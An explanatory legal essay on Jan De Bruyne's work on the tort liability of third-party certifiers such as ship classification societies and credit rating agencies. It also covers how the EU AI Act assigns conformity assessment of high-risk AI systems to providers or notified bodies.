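# Jan De Bruyne on the liability of third-party certifiers, and what it means for certifying AI systems

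## What is a third-party certifier, and why does De Bruyne want certifiers to face liability?

A third-party certifier is a body independent of its client that attests that a product, service, piece of information or person meets a standard. Classification societies do this for ships, credit rating agencies for bonds, and testing bodies for products such as medical devices. The client usually pays for the certificate, but other people rely on it. When a certificate is wrong, those who lose money or get hurt are often third parties, who had no contract with the certifier. Whether they can claim compensation from the certifier is a matter of tort liability, the duty to compensate someone for wrongful harm even without a contract.

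Jan De Bruyne, a Belgian legal scholar, wrote his doctoral thesis on this problem at Ghent University and defended it in September 2018. His book *Third-Party Certifiers* (Kluwer Law International, 2019) examines what obligations certifiers have, when they should be liable, and which legal mechanisms would make certificates more accurate and reliable. It covers finance, transport, products and medical devices, and compares several European countries, Australia and the United States. According to Singapore Management University's profile of him, he also became interested in damage caused by AI systems during his doctorate. He joined the Centre for IT & IP Law at KU Leuven in October 2019 and now heads it. His 2023 chapter combines the two subjects.

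### Who relies on a ship's certificate

A shipowner knows far more about the state of a hull than the company that wants to charter the ship, the insurer that covers it or the trader whose cargo it carries. If each of them sent a surveyor, they would pay several times over for the same inspection, and many deals would not be worth the trouble. A certificate lets all of them rely on one inspection. In *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies* (2019), an article in the European Review of Private Law, De Bruyne describes the certifier's economic function as supplying information that the public would otherwise lack and without which some markets would barely work.

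Shipping shows how heavily people can rely on certificates. Hull and machinery insurers use a ship's certificate before they offer cover, and so do the insurers that cover shipowners' liabilities to others. Cargo owners seldom check a ship's status, because they assume that an unclassed ship would not be in service. The insurer Skuld explains in *Liability of Classification Societies* (2011) that its rules require a ship to stay fully classed with a society that Skuld approves, and that it considers it practically impossible to operate a ship commercially without a certificate.

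The societies behind these certificates include Lloyd's Register, Bureau Veritas, the Italian society RINA and DNV GL. They have two roles, and the difference matters for liability. In the private role, a society writes its own technical rules for the hull and structure, inspects the ship under a contract with the shipowner or shipyard, and issues a class certificate. The public role comes from international law, which obliges the flag state (the state whose flag the ship flies) to ensure that its ships are safe. Many flag states lack the technical staff for this, so they authorise a classification society to inspect and certify ships for them. The society then acts as a recognised organisation and issues statutory certificates, which the law requires, whereas class certification can be voluntary.

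The same classification society often both classes a ship and certifies its safety for the flag state. RINA renewed the class certificate of the tanker *Erika* in November 1999 and had also issued it a safety certificate on behalf of Malta, its flag state. The *Erika* sank that year and polluted the French coast. De Bruyne starts from disasters of this kind, which show that a ship can have valid certificates and still be unfit to sail.

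### How the threat of damages is supposed to work

De Bruyne draws his theory from the economic analysis of law, especially the work of Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner. Writers in this tradition see tort law mainly as a way to prevent accidents, while others see it as a way to right a wrong between two people. In his 2019 article, De Bruyne argues that a certifier decides how thoroughly to inspect by comparing what an inspection costs with what it brings in. The certifier leaves out the harm that a wrong certificate does to crews, cargo owners or people on the coast, because others bear it. Economists call such a cost an externality. Once courts make the certifier pay for that harm, expected damages become one of its costs. It will then take every precaution that costs less than the harm prevented, and none that costs more. Inspections therefore become more careful and certificates more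 accurate.

The following example uses invented figures, not De Bruyne's. Suppose a further inspection costs €20,000 and cuts the chance of a €10 million loss from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm falls by €50,000, from €100,000 to €50,000, so the inspection is worth doing. A certifier that has to pay for every such loss will do it. But if the certifier would have to pay in only one case in five, because victims cannot prove their claim, the law bars it, or nobody sues, the inspection saves the certifier only €10,000 in expected damages. That is half of what the inspection costs, so the certifier skips it.

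In general terms, let *c* be the cost of a precaution, *d* the reduction in the probability of a loss, *L* the size of the loss and *s* the share of cases in which the certifier has to pay. The precaution is worthwhile for society when *c* < *d* × *L*, but for the certifier only when *c* < *s* × *d* × *L*. In the example, the certifier inspects only if *s* exceeds 40%. A legal cap on damages has the same effect as a low *s*. A certifier that always pays, but never more than €2 million, also saves only €10,000 in expected damages by inspecting. In these terms, De Bruyne's complaint about shipping is that court rulings and state immunity keep *s* too low.

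This argument assumes that certifiers weigh costs and benefits. De Bruyne acknowledges that behavioural economists dispute this assumption for people in general, but he argues that classification societies differ from motorists. Motorists already drive carefully to avoid being hurt, and they react instinctively at the wheel, so the prospect of a lawsuit adds little. Classification societies are professional, profit-seeking firms with time to weigh the costs and benefits of a decision. He adds that legislation on their independence already pushes them towards rational decisions. It also helps his case that surveyors do not normally sail in the ships they inspect, so they lack the motorist's fear of being hurt. But a firm that is good at weighing costs may also find cheaper ways to deal with liability than improving its inspections.

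That worry comes up in De Bruyne's earlier work on finance. *How the Threat of Holding Credit Rating Agencies Liable* (2015) compares rival reforms, including a public rating agency and a board that would assign agencies to issuers, and concludes that liability is the most promising. It builds on a 1990 article by Gregory Husisian. An agency can find a mistake more cheaply than thousands of investors can, because it has the expertise and often the issuer's confidential data. Without liability, it will invest too little in accuracy, since some of its errors go undetected. If it has to pay for its errors, it must raise its fees, and careless agencies will lose business to careful ones. Husisian still thought liability for negligence was hard to justify economically, but De Bruyne thinks the 2008 financial crisis weakened Husisian's reasons.

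De Bruyne argues that liability helps only if the market cannot produce accurate certificates by itself and courts can tell careless work from careful work that turned out badly. To show that courts can do this, he relies on an Australian case, *Bathurst*, in which the Federal Court held the rating agency Standard & Poor's liable to investors with whom it had no contract. The agency had accepted a volatility figure of 15% from the bank that created the financial product, when a simple calculation would have given about 28%. The judges saw the fault easily, even though the product was complicated.

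De Bruyne also cites *Bathurst* as an example of a judgment changing behaviour, though the example is ambiguous. A rating agreement between Moody's and a Belgian company added a clause, applying only to Australia, that warned retail clients not to base investment decisions on the rating. De Bruyne takes this as a direct result of the judgment, which is plausible. But the clause only addresses who may rely on the rating and does nothing to improve the rating itself.

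De Bruyne reports a related objection from the legal scholar Claire Hill: if liability depends on fault, an agency can protect itself by adopting and following proper procedures, even if its models rest on false assumptions. One response is strict liability, which drops the fault requirement and so spares courts from having to define diligence. Alessio Pacces and Alessandro Romano proposed it in *A Strict Liability Regime for Rating Agencies* (2014), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. In 2015, De Bruyne left open the choice between fault-based and strict liability. He responded to the complaint that liability would merely produce more paperwork by saying that European and American law already required agencies to keep extensive records.

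### Evidence that liability changes behaviour

The main empirical study discussed in De Bruyne's 2019 article is a working paper on hospitals by Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black. They studied caps on the damages patients can win for non-economic harm such as pain and suffering. If liability deters carelessness, such caps should make hospitals less careful. Zabinski and Black compared five American states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not, using standard indicators of adverse events in hospital. Preventable adverse events became more common where caps applied. The published version, *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), reports the same result.

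De Bruyne also cites Gary Schwartz, who reviewed the evidence in 1994. Schwartz rejected the strong claim that tort law deters as precisely as economic models predict, but accepted the moderate claim that it deters significantly in one sector after another. De Bruyne also lists studies in which tort law did not have the expected effect, including one on fault and no-fault rules for traffic accidents and one by Jonathan Cardi and colleagues (2012) on whether tort law deters individuals. At least those two studies concern the kind of person he has already distinguished from certifiers, so he can accept their results and keep his theory.

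The medical evidence, which is relevant because hospitals are professional organisations too, gives him less support. The economists Currie and MacLeod describe a 1996 study by Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan in which limits on liability had no significant effect on the health of elderly heart patients. Frakes and Jena noted that there was little direct evidence that malpractice law deters physicians. Even an admiring review of Zabinski and Black's paper, published on the legal scholarship review site Jotwell, called the overall answer so far "maddeningly inconclusive". Schwartz's moderate version is about the strongest claim this literature supports.

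None of these studies is about certifiers, whose mistakes do harm only when combined with someone else's defective ship or bad loan. The closest test comes from finance. In 2010 the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies and for the regulator to penalise them. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), Dimitrov, Palia and Tang compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act, using data from 2006 to 2012. If De Bruyne's mechanism were the main one, ratings should have become more accurate.

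The rating agencies became more pessimistic after the Act. Other things being equal, the odds that a bond was rated below investment grade rose by a factor of 1.19. The odds of a false warning, which the study defines as a low rating on a bond that did not default within a year, rose by a factor of 1.84. Investors seem to have noticed, because prices fell less after a downgrade. The average fall in the bond's price shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%, and the fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%.

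Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to lopsided penalties. An agency risks a lawsuit when a highly rated bond defaults, but hardly anyone sues over a poor rating on a company that survives, so it is safer to give everyone lower ratings. This may have hurt companies, too. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that low-rated firms cut their borrowing and investment after the Act, compared with similar unrated firms.

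This is a serious problem for the claim that liability produces accuracy, but it does not refute it. The Act introduced lawsuits and regulatory penalties at the same time, so the study cannot isolate the effect of liability. The study also covers ordinary corporate bonds, whereas the disastrous errors before 2008 were in ratings of structured products such as mortgage-backed securities, and it cautions that its results may not apply there. Other studies, using different samples, have found that some rating changes became more informative after the Act. Still, in theory a certifier facing liability would take every worthwhile precaution and no others, and the prediction that it would take no others looks weak.

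Another part of the Act exposed agencies to liability as experts for ratings that appeared in the official documents for a new security, and the agencies reacted more drastically. They refused permission to include their ratings, the market for asset-backed securities froze, and the regulator suspended the rule for those products. De Bruyne reports this episode in the 2015 article. He replies that if unlimited liability drives certifiers out of the market, the debate should turn to the form liability takes, for instance whether to cap it.

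The balance may be different for a classification society. It too runs little risk of a lawsuit from third parties when it demands an unnecessary repair, so liability pushes it to be strict. But the shipowner has to pay for that repair and can take the ship to another society, which gives the society a commercial reason to be lenient.

### Does it matter that the client pays?

Many critics see that commercial pressure as the underlying problem. The firm under inspection chooses and pays the inspector. A dissatisfied shipowner can "class hop" to a classification society that is cheaper or less strict, and the threat is greater when the owner has a large fleet. According to De Bruyne, the societies' public role adds to the pressure, because a society that insists on safety improvements on behalf of a flag state may lose the same owner's private business. Flag states are not impartial either,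 because they earn money from the ships on their registers.

De Bruyne accepts all of this but denies that payment by the client makes certificates unreliable by itself. He cites research in which rating agencies' concern for their reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. He also points to the size of the leading classification societies. Bureau Veritas had revenue of €4.55 billion in 2016 and 400,000 clients, or about €11,400 per client. Lloyd's Register took in £881 million. Firms of this size also earn money from consultancy and from certification in other industries, so no single shipowner can easily pressure them. De Bruyne concludes that if removing the conflict would not necessarily improve certificates, a real risk of liability becomes all the more important as a safeguard. He takes the idea of a safeguard from an American judgment on credit ratings, which held that companies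 may lawfully do business despite a conflict of interest if proper safeguards are in place.

De Bruyne had been harsher about rating agencies in his 2015 article. He noted that up to 95% of an agency's revenue came from the issuers it rated, which he thought created an inherent risk of inflated ratings, and he found the agencies' appeal to their reputation unconvincing. He reaches the same remedy in both articles, though he sees the problem rather differently in each.

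Research on ratings gives the critics considerable support. Dimitrov and colleagues list half a dozen papers that back the charge of bias under the client-pays model, which rating agencies adopted in the 1970s. They also describe work by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, who found that the ratings of Moody's and Standard & Poor's got worse as a third agency, Fitch, won market share. That finding bears directly on De Bruyne's argument from size, because many small clients who can all go elsewhere are enough to put pressure on a certifier to be lenient, even if no single client is dominant. Average revenue per client does not measure that pressure.

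Yet client payment does not always make certification unreliable. In *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, Lytton treats fire safety and kosher food as fields where private certification has proved reliable, though manufacturers in both commonly pay for the mark. Lytton examines the conditions that make this possible, which seems the more useful question.

De Bruyne limits his point about size to the major societies, which matters more than he acknowledges. A small society may depend on a handful of shipowners. It may also have so few assets that a judgment for hundreds of millions would do it no more harm than a judgment for ten million. Liability is therefore likely to work best on the large societies, which De Bruyne already considers fairly independent. It is likely to work worst on the small ones, which have the most reason to please their clients, unless the law also requires them to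 carry insurance.

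## When can people harmed by a wrong ship certificate recover, and what would De Bruyne change?

No international treaty sets out when a classification society must pay for harm caused by a wrong certificate. The Comité Maritime International, a private body that works to unify maritime law, set up a working group on classification societies in 1992, but the group decided at its first session to leave out civil liability. De Bruyne therefore turns to national law, where recovery depends largely on whether the claimant had a contract with the society.

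Claimants who have a contract with the classification society can recover more easily, though the award may be small. In *Contractual Liability of Classification Societies in Belgium* (2016), De Bruyne discusses a dispute over the ship *Dune*. The Antwerp Court of Appeal found that the society had negligently issued a class certificate before finishing the preparatory work. The court awarded €35,000, an amount it estimated on grounds of fairness, but refused to award the cost of making the ship seaworthy. In an earlier case, the *Paula*, the same court refused to apply a clause that excluded any liability for a certificate, because the clause would have made the society's obligations meaningless.

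Third parties have to rely on tort liability, and many of their claims fail before a court even considers how good the inspection was.

### Does the society owe the victim a duty of care?

In English law, a careless person has to pay damages only if they owed the victim a duty of care. The leading case on classification societies is the House of Lords' *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995). In February 1986 the hull of the *Nicholas H* cracked while the ship was carrying lead and zinc from South America. A surveyor from the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK) inspected the ship off Puerto Rico and recommended permanent repairs in dry dock. The owners objected because they would have had to unload the cargo, and the surveyor then let the ship sail after temporary repairs. The new welds cracked the next day, and the ship sank a week after sailing, with a cargo worth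 more than $6 million.

The cargo owners recovered only about $500,000 from the shipowners, because the law limits a shipowner's liability according to the ship's tonnage. They sued NKK for the remaining $5.7 million. For the appeal, both sides assumed that the surveyor had been careless and that this had caused the loss, so the judges only had to decide whether NKK owed the cargo owners a duty of care.

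English courts impose a duty only if the defendant could have foreseen the harm, the relationship between the parties was close enough ("proximity"), and the duty would be fair, just and reasonable. The cargo owners argued that foreseeability was enough because they had suffered physical damage, not pure economic loss. Lord Steyn, whose opinion four of the five judges supported, disagreed. He assumed proximity and decided the case on whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable.

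His main reason was that international rules on the carriage of goods and the tonnage limit already divided the risk between cargo owners and shipowners. A society facing new claims would pass its insurance costs on to shipowners or demand indemnities from them, so shipowners would pay for losses that the rules had spared them. He also feared that societies would become defensive, or refuse to survey the damaged ships that most needed surveying. He added that NKK was a non-profit body that worked for safety at sea and did a job that states would otherwise have to do.

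That last reason fits badly with De Bruyne's picture of societies as profit-seeking firms. Lord Steyn based it on evidence about NKK, and a court could hardly apply it to Bureau Veritas, which made an operating profit of about €610 million in 2016. Even Lloyd's Register, which has charitable status, made £79 million that year.

NKK was acting in its private role. De Bruyne thinks English courts may be even less willing to find a duty when a classification society acts for a flag state, because it is then performing the state's own task. Claimants who have lost only money are in a weak position in either case. Skuld describes the *Morning Watch* case, in which a buyer relied on a class certificate and then found the ship unseaworthy. He lost because the court saw the purpose of classification as protecting safety at sea, not commercial interests. Spain also failed to recover in the United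 States after the tanker *Prestige* sank off its coast in 2002. It claimed $1 billion from the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), but a New York judge dismissed the claim. According to Hughes Hubbard, the law firm that defended ABS, she ruled that the claim would fail even if ABS had been reckless.

People who suffer physical injury have a better chance of recovering damages. The facts of *Perrett v. Collins and Others* (1998), reported in Lloyd's Law Reports, closely resemble ship certification. A man built an aircraft from a kit, an inspector approved it, and the Popular Flying Association issued a certificate that it was fit to fly. The propeller did not match the gearbox, and a passenger was injured when the aircraft crashed. The association was a private company, but it exercised powers delegated by the Civil Aviation Authority. The Court of Appeal held that both the inspector and the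 association owed the passenger a duty of care. Lord Justice Hobhouse said that *Marc Rich* was irrelevant to personal injury cases. *The Negligence Liability of Public Authorities*, a note on the case in Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly, identifies the nature of the harm as the court's crucial consideration.

De Bruyne concludes that a classification society is more likely to owe a duty to injured crew or passengers. Lord Lloyd, the one dissenting judge in *Marc Rich*, thought this almost self-evident. He pointed out that the surveyor could not legally stop the *Nicholas H*, but in practice the ship would never have sailed without the surveyor's approval.

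Courts elsewhere have been more generous to commercial claimants. Skuld reports a case in Genoa in which German port inspectors detained a fully classed ship for its defects, and the charterers had to find another ship for their cargo. The Italian court found that the society's surveyor had been grossly negligent and that the charterers were entitled to rely on the certificate. The charterers recovered most of their loss from the society. The court reasoned that people in shipping make commercial decisions based on these certificates and that the societies know this, which is almost the opposite of the view that defeated the claim by the buyer of the *Morning Watch*.

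### Whom does the safety rule protect?

Dutch law has a different obstacle, which De Bruyne explains through the *Duwbak Linda* case. A classification society had inspected the *Linda* for the Dutch Shipping Inspectorate and certified that it met the safety rules for ships on the Rhine. A year later the ship capsized while loading at a dredging installation, which it damaged. Its bottom plating had corroded, and the rules required the society to inspect that part of the hull. The installation's owner sued the society and the Dutch state.

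The Dutch Supreme Court rejected both claims on 7 May 2004. Under Article 6:163 of the Dutch Civil Code, someone who breaks a rule has to pay damages only if the rule exists to protect against the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The court considers which people the rule protects, which types of harm it covers, and how the harm came about. It held that the Rhine rules served public safety in general and did not protect the installation owner's individual financial interests. The ship had damaged the owner's property, so this was not pure economic loss in the usual sense, although De Bruyne calls the loss economic. The Dutch rule can therefore block a claim for physical damage too.

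In *De relativiteit van wettelijke normen*, a Dutch thesis on this requirement, Den Hollander (2016) compares twelve Supreme Court cases. He finds that in *Duwbak Linda* and similar cases, the court looked for signs in the legislation or its history that lawmakers wanted to protect individual financial interests, and rejected the claim where it found none. He accepts that fear of a flood of claims may also have influenced the court, but he thinks the missing signs are the more plausible explanation. If he is right, Dutch lawmakers could remove the obstacle by stating in the safety rules whom those rules protect.

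### When a society relies on state immunity

Under customary international law, the courts of one country cannot judge the sovereign acts of another. Most countries no longer extend this immunity to a state's commercial dealings. A society that inspects ships for a flag state can argue that it shares the state's immunity. The model agreement that states use to authorise societies lends this argument some support, because it gives the society the same legal defences that the state would have had.

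One of the oldest cases De Bruyne cites is *Sundance Cruises Corporation v. the American Bureau of Shipping* (ABS), decided in 1993 by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In June 1984 the *Sundancer*, a car ferry newly converted into a cruise ship, hit a rock off British Columbia. Water spread through two holes in a bulkhead and through waste-water pipes that lacked valves, and the ship sank. ABS had certified the ship about two weeks earlier and reported neither defect. The owners claimed $264 million from ABS, which had charged $85,000.

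The *Sundancer* flew the flag of the Bahamas, so the judges applied Bahamian law. A Bahamian statute gives anyone authorised under the country's shipping act immunity from suit for what they do in good faith. The judges held that this covered the statutory certificates but not the class certificate, which served private purposes. The claim over the class certificate still failed, because the owners had not shown that it caused them any damage and because, the judges held, owners cannot treat such a certificate as a guarantee that their ship is soundly built.

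The judges in this case relied on an ordinary statute, which the Bahamas could repeal, although De Bruyne presents the case as one of immunity from jurisdiction under international law. The claimant was the society's client rather than a third party, but the statute's protection isn't limited to claims by clients.

Later courts distinguished less clearly between the two kinds of certificate. After the *Erika* disaster, a French local authority sued RINA, which claimed immunity because it had acted for Malta as well as for the shipowner. The Paris criminal court rejected this claim in 2008 because RINA had inspected the ship in the shipowner's interest. In 2010 the Court of Appeal considered statutory certificates to be acts of public authority, and it seemed willing to extend immunity to class certificates too, since international safety conventions refer to class rules. It still ruled against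 RINA on immunity, because RINA had waived any it had by taking part in the proceedings. France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, also relied on that waiver in 2012 and did not decide whether a classification society can have immunity at all.

A court in Genoa did decide that question in the same year. The ferry *Al-Salam Boccaccio 98* had sunk in the Red Sea after a fire on its car deck. RINA had classed the ship and certified it for Panama. An association of victims' families claimed $132 million, arguing that RINA should have withdrawn the ship's class. The court accepted that RINA was immune. It called the distinction between class and statutory certificates arbitrary, because a ship needs both to sail, and it relied partly on the *Erika* judgment. The court never decided whether RINA had been careless, even though the claim concerned people who had died, the kind of victim with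 a stronger claim under *Perrett*.

### What *LG v Rina* changed

The EU Court of Justice reconsidered the issue on 7 May 2020, after De Bruyne's article appeared. *LG v Rina* (case C-641/18) concerned another claim by survivors and relatives over the same ferry, whose sinking killed more than 1,000 people. EU jurisdiction rules cover only civil and commercial matters, so the Genoa court asked whether they allowed it to hear the case and whether RINA's immunity prevented it from doing so.

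The Court of Justice held that a company can act on a state's behalf without exercising the state's powers. RINA had checked the ship against requirements set by others, for a fee, under a contract with the shipowner. Immunity would not prevent the Genoa court from hearing the case, provided that court found that RINA had not used public powers. The judges also cited the preamble to the EU's Directive 2009/15, under which only states can invoke immunity and they cannot delegate it. Ulfbeck and Møllmann (2019), in *Public Function Liability of Classification Societies*, note that the Genoa court had dismissed that passage in 2012 because Italy had not written it into its own law.

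The judgment removes most of the immunity problem for victims who sue an EU society in its home country, but they still have to prove fault and causation and satisfy any rules on duty or protective purpose that apply to their claim. The ruling would not have helped the cargo owners in *Marc Rich* or the installation owner in *Duwbak Linda*, because immunity did not decide either case. It also does not bind courts outside the EU, such as those in New York, where ABS had its headquarters at the time of the *Sundancer* case.

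### Two EU laws on the liability of certifiers

Directive 2009/15 deals with liability, but in a way that gives victims no direct claim. Article 5 requires a member state that delegates ship inspections to make an agreement with the classification society. If a court then holds the state liable for harm that the society caused, the state can recover money from the society on these terms:

| The society's fault | Harm | What the state can recover |
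|---|---|---|
| Wilful act or omission, or gross negligence | Injury, death or property damage | Full compensation |
| Negligent or reckless act or omission | Injury or death | Compensation that the state may cap, but at no less than €4 million |
| Negligent or reckless act or omission | Property damage | Compensation that the state may cap, but at no less than €2 million |

De Bruyne complains that the directive defines neither "reckless" nor "gross negligence" and gives no standard for judging them. If a state has set the lowest permitted cap, a society that causes €100 million of damage to property owes €2 million if a court calls its conduct reckless and the full amount if the court calls it grossly negligent. The state can recover only if a court first holds it liable. In *Duwbak Linda* the claims against the Dutch state and the society both failed, so the state would have had nothing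 to recover under such a right.

The EU went further with credit rating agencies. Article 35a of its regulation on these agencies, added in 2013, lets investors and issuers claim damages directly from an agency. They can recover only if the agency broke one of a list of specific rules, intentionally or through gross negligence, and the breach affected the rating. An investor must also have reasonably relied on the rating when deciding to buy, hold or sell. The claimant must give the court detailed information that points to a breach, but the court must consider that an investor may have no access to the agency's internal records.

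Article 35a leaves the meaning of "gross negligence" to national law, so De Bruyne's complaint about vague terms also applies here. A claim requires more than ordinary carelessness, which makes the article narrower than general tort law in many countries. But it defines who may sue, and third parties in shipping have no equivalent provision.

### De Bruyne's reforms

De Bruyne wants to raise the risk of liability for societies that act for flag states. For the short term, he suggests reversing the burden of proof on negligence, restricting the societies' immunity by law and adding peer review of their work. He leaves the details to his doctoral thesis.

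With a reversed burden, the society would have to show that it had inspected the ship carefully. That could help claimants a good deal when the evidence is old. In the charterers' case in Genoa, the court had to appoint two surveyors to work out what state the ship had been in when the society inspected it more than a year earlier. But a reversed burden would not have helped the claimants in *Marc Rich*, where the judges already assumed that the surveyor had been careless, or in *Duwbak Linda*. Restricting immunity would address the Genoa ruling on the *Al-Salam Boccaccio 98*, and *LG v Rina* has since achieved much of that restriction within the EU. Peer review might expose a careless society before an accident, but it would not give anyone a claim.

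The short-term list therefore leaves two of the three obstacles in place. To remove them, lawmakers would have to state that certification rules also protect particular third parties, as they did for investors in Article 35a. Den Hollander's reading of the Dutch cases suggests that courts would follow such a statement.

In the long term, De Bruyne would reconsider the double role. Flag states could pay for statutory inspections, or each society could be required to choose between private and public work. If flag states paid, societies would not depend on shipowners for payment in their public role, but flag states have their own commercial interests and may not want a strict inspector either. Requiring a choice would make it clearer on whose behalf a society acted, but two organisations would then inspect many of the same parts of a ship, at the owner's expense. De Bruyne mentions a 1992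 British parliamentary report that instead recommended combining the two roles, so that a society would class a ship only if it met both the class rules and the public safety requirements.

### Would more liability be too much?

Judges have raised several objections to holding classification societies liable. Lord Steyn thought a duty to the owners of the *Nicholas H*'s cargo would extend to every kind of survey, and NKK carried out about 14,500 surveys a year. He also expected an extra layer of insurance to make claims slower and more expensive to settle. In the *Sundancer* case, the Second Circuit thought classification could not survive if a society that charged a fee of $85,000 was exposed to a claim of $264 million.

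De Bruyne's 2019 article cites the first two objections only as evidence that judges consider the economic effects of liability, and it does not answer them. His closest reply is his 2015 argument about rating agencies, that a threat of crushing damages is a reason to discuss caps and other limits. Lord Lloyd, dissenting in *Marc Rich*, answered Lord Steyn more directly. He would have distinguished a surveyor who inspects a damaged ship with its cargo on board from one who carries out a routine periodic survey. He pointed out that the court had heard no evidence that societies were uninsured or that the extra cost of insurance would be significant. He also doubted NKK's suggestion that it might not survive such claims.

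Some rough arithmetic supports him. If NKK had lost one case as large as *Marc Rich* every year, the $5.7 million would have come to about $390 per survey. But the *Sundancer* claim was about 3,100 times the fee, and a few claims of that size could ruin a smaller society. A cap on liability would help, but it would also weaken deterrence. Comparing a claim with the fee is also less persuasive when a third party sues, because a passenger, unlike a shipowner, has no say in the fee or the risk that goes with it.

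Lord Steyn's prediction that societies would demand indemnities from shipowners is a bigger problem for De Bruyne. In his 2016 article, De Bruyne notes that Belgian courts generally accept clauses in which the shipowner promises to cover the society's losses. Lord Lloyd doubted that societies could pass on their insurance costs, because they compete for clients. That competition might also limit their power to demand indemnities. But if a society has an indemnity from a solvent owner, a judgment costs the society little, and liability gives it little more reason to inspect carefully. A reform that relies on deterrence would have to restrict these clauses as well.

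## Which AI systems need an outside certificate, and what does De Bruyne say about certifying them?

Private certifiers also have a role under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and places strict duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Before a high-risk system is marketed or put into service, it needs a conformity assessment to show whether it meets the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, accuracy, cybersecurity and other matters.

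For some systems, a notified body does this. It is an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments that EU law requires an outsider to do. Notified bodies are the Act's nearest equivalent to classification societies. But for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider assesses its own system.

### Who assesses which system

An AI system can be high-risk because of its purpose or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists the purposes, which include biometrics, education, employment and critical infrastructure. Products count if EU product law already requires an outside assessment of them, as it does for many medical devices.

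According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 43*, whether a biometric system needs an outside assessment depends on technical standards. The provider may assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, or common specifications, which the Commission can adopt as a substitute. It may instead choose a notified body, and it must use one if neither standards nor specifications exist or if it has followed them only in part. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

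Providers of all other Annex III systems use "internal control". The steps are listed in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the rules. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation, and checks its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale. This is not third-party certification, because no independent party attests to anything. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses later, but it must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

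AI in products follows the procedure in the relevant product law, with the AI requirements added to it. The EU changed this part of the Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which also postponed the duties for high-risk systems:

| AI system | Who assesses it | When the high-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
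| Biometric identification, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III uses, such as education and employment | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Usually a notified body, under the product's own procedure | 2 August 2028 |
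| Machinery, vehicles and aircraft | Depends on separate laws for each sector | By 2 August 2028 for machinery |

The original dates were August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for products. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without a certificate as long as the design doesn't change. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

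The July amendments also seem to have closed a gap in the product route. Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues work at the German Accreditation Body, which checks the competence of certifiers. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), they compared the procedures in EU product laws with the AI Act's procedure for notified bodies. They found that several product procedures include no audit of the manufacturer's quality management system, so nobody outside the company would check how it monitors its AI after sale. They completed the article before the amendments, which now require an assessment of that system and periodic audits for AI in products too.

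Another problem that Jacobs and colleagues identify remains. AI in a product is high-risk only if product law already requires an outside assessment, and lawmakers may have decided when to require one without considering the danger AI adds. For example, custom-made diagnostic software can fall into the highest risk class for medical devices because a wrong decision may kill the patient, but custom-made devices in that class need an outside assessment only if they are implants. AI in such software would therefore not count as high-risk under the product rule.

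Some product laws let manufacturers avoid a notified body by relying on harmonised standards. Manufacturers may still do this, but only if they also apply standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

### What a notified body examines

Under the European Commission's text of *Annex VII*, the notified body first assesses the provider's quality management system, meaning the procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI. It then examines the technical documentation of the individual system. Where relevant, the provider must give the body full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. The body can require more evidence or tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.

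A notified body can examine the trained model and its parameters, the numerical values that result from training, only if it gives reasons and has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking the system. This restriction protects trade secrets, but it also means that a body may certify a system without examining the model directly.

Access is even more complicated when the provider has built its system on another company's model. The European Union's amending regulation requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the model's supplier will provide. A notified body's access may therefore depend on terms that its client negotiated long before the assessment.

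If the system passes, the body issues a certificate. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. *Article 44*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, limits certificates to four years for Annex III systems and five years for AI in products, though the body can renew them after a reassessment. While a certificate is valid, the body carries out periodic audits and may test the system again. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault in time.

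Software can change many times in four years. The provider has to tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or its purpose. The body then decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough or the system must be assessed again. A "substantial modification" always requires a new assessment.

Systems that continue to learn after sale are an exception. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider defined them in advance and described them in the documentation for the first assessment. In such cases the body is partly approving a plan for future changes.

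### Who can become a notified body

The European Commission's text of *Article 31* requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. They and their assessment staff cannot take part in designing or marketing high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that might compromise their judgement. De Bruyne was more relaxed about consultancy by large classification societies. The provider still chooses and pays the notified body, so the familiar conflict of interest remains. *Annex VII* reduces this conflict slightly by requiring the provider to declare that it has not submitted the same application to another body.

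Notified bodies also need permanent staff who understand the relevant types of AI, and enough expertise to judge any work they contract out. The July amendments added a list of codes that define what each body may assess. Some codes refer to the product or the biometric use, and others to the technology, with separate codes for systems that process images, generative AI, and emerging technologies such as AI agents. A body with experience of image recognition in scanners would not automatically qualify to assess an agent.

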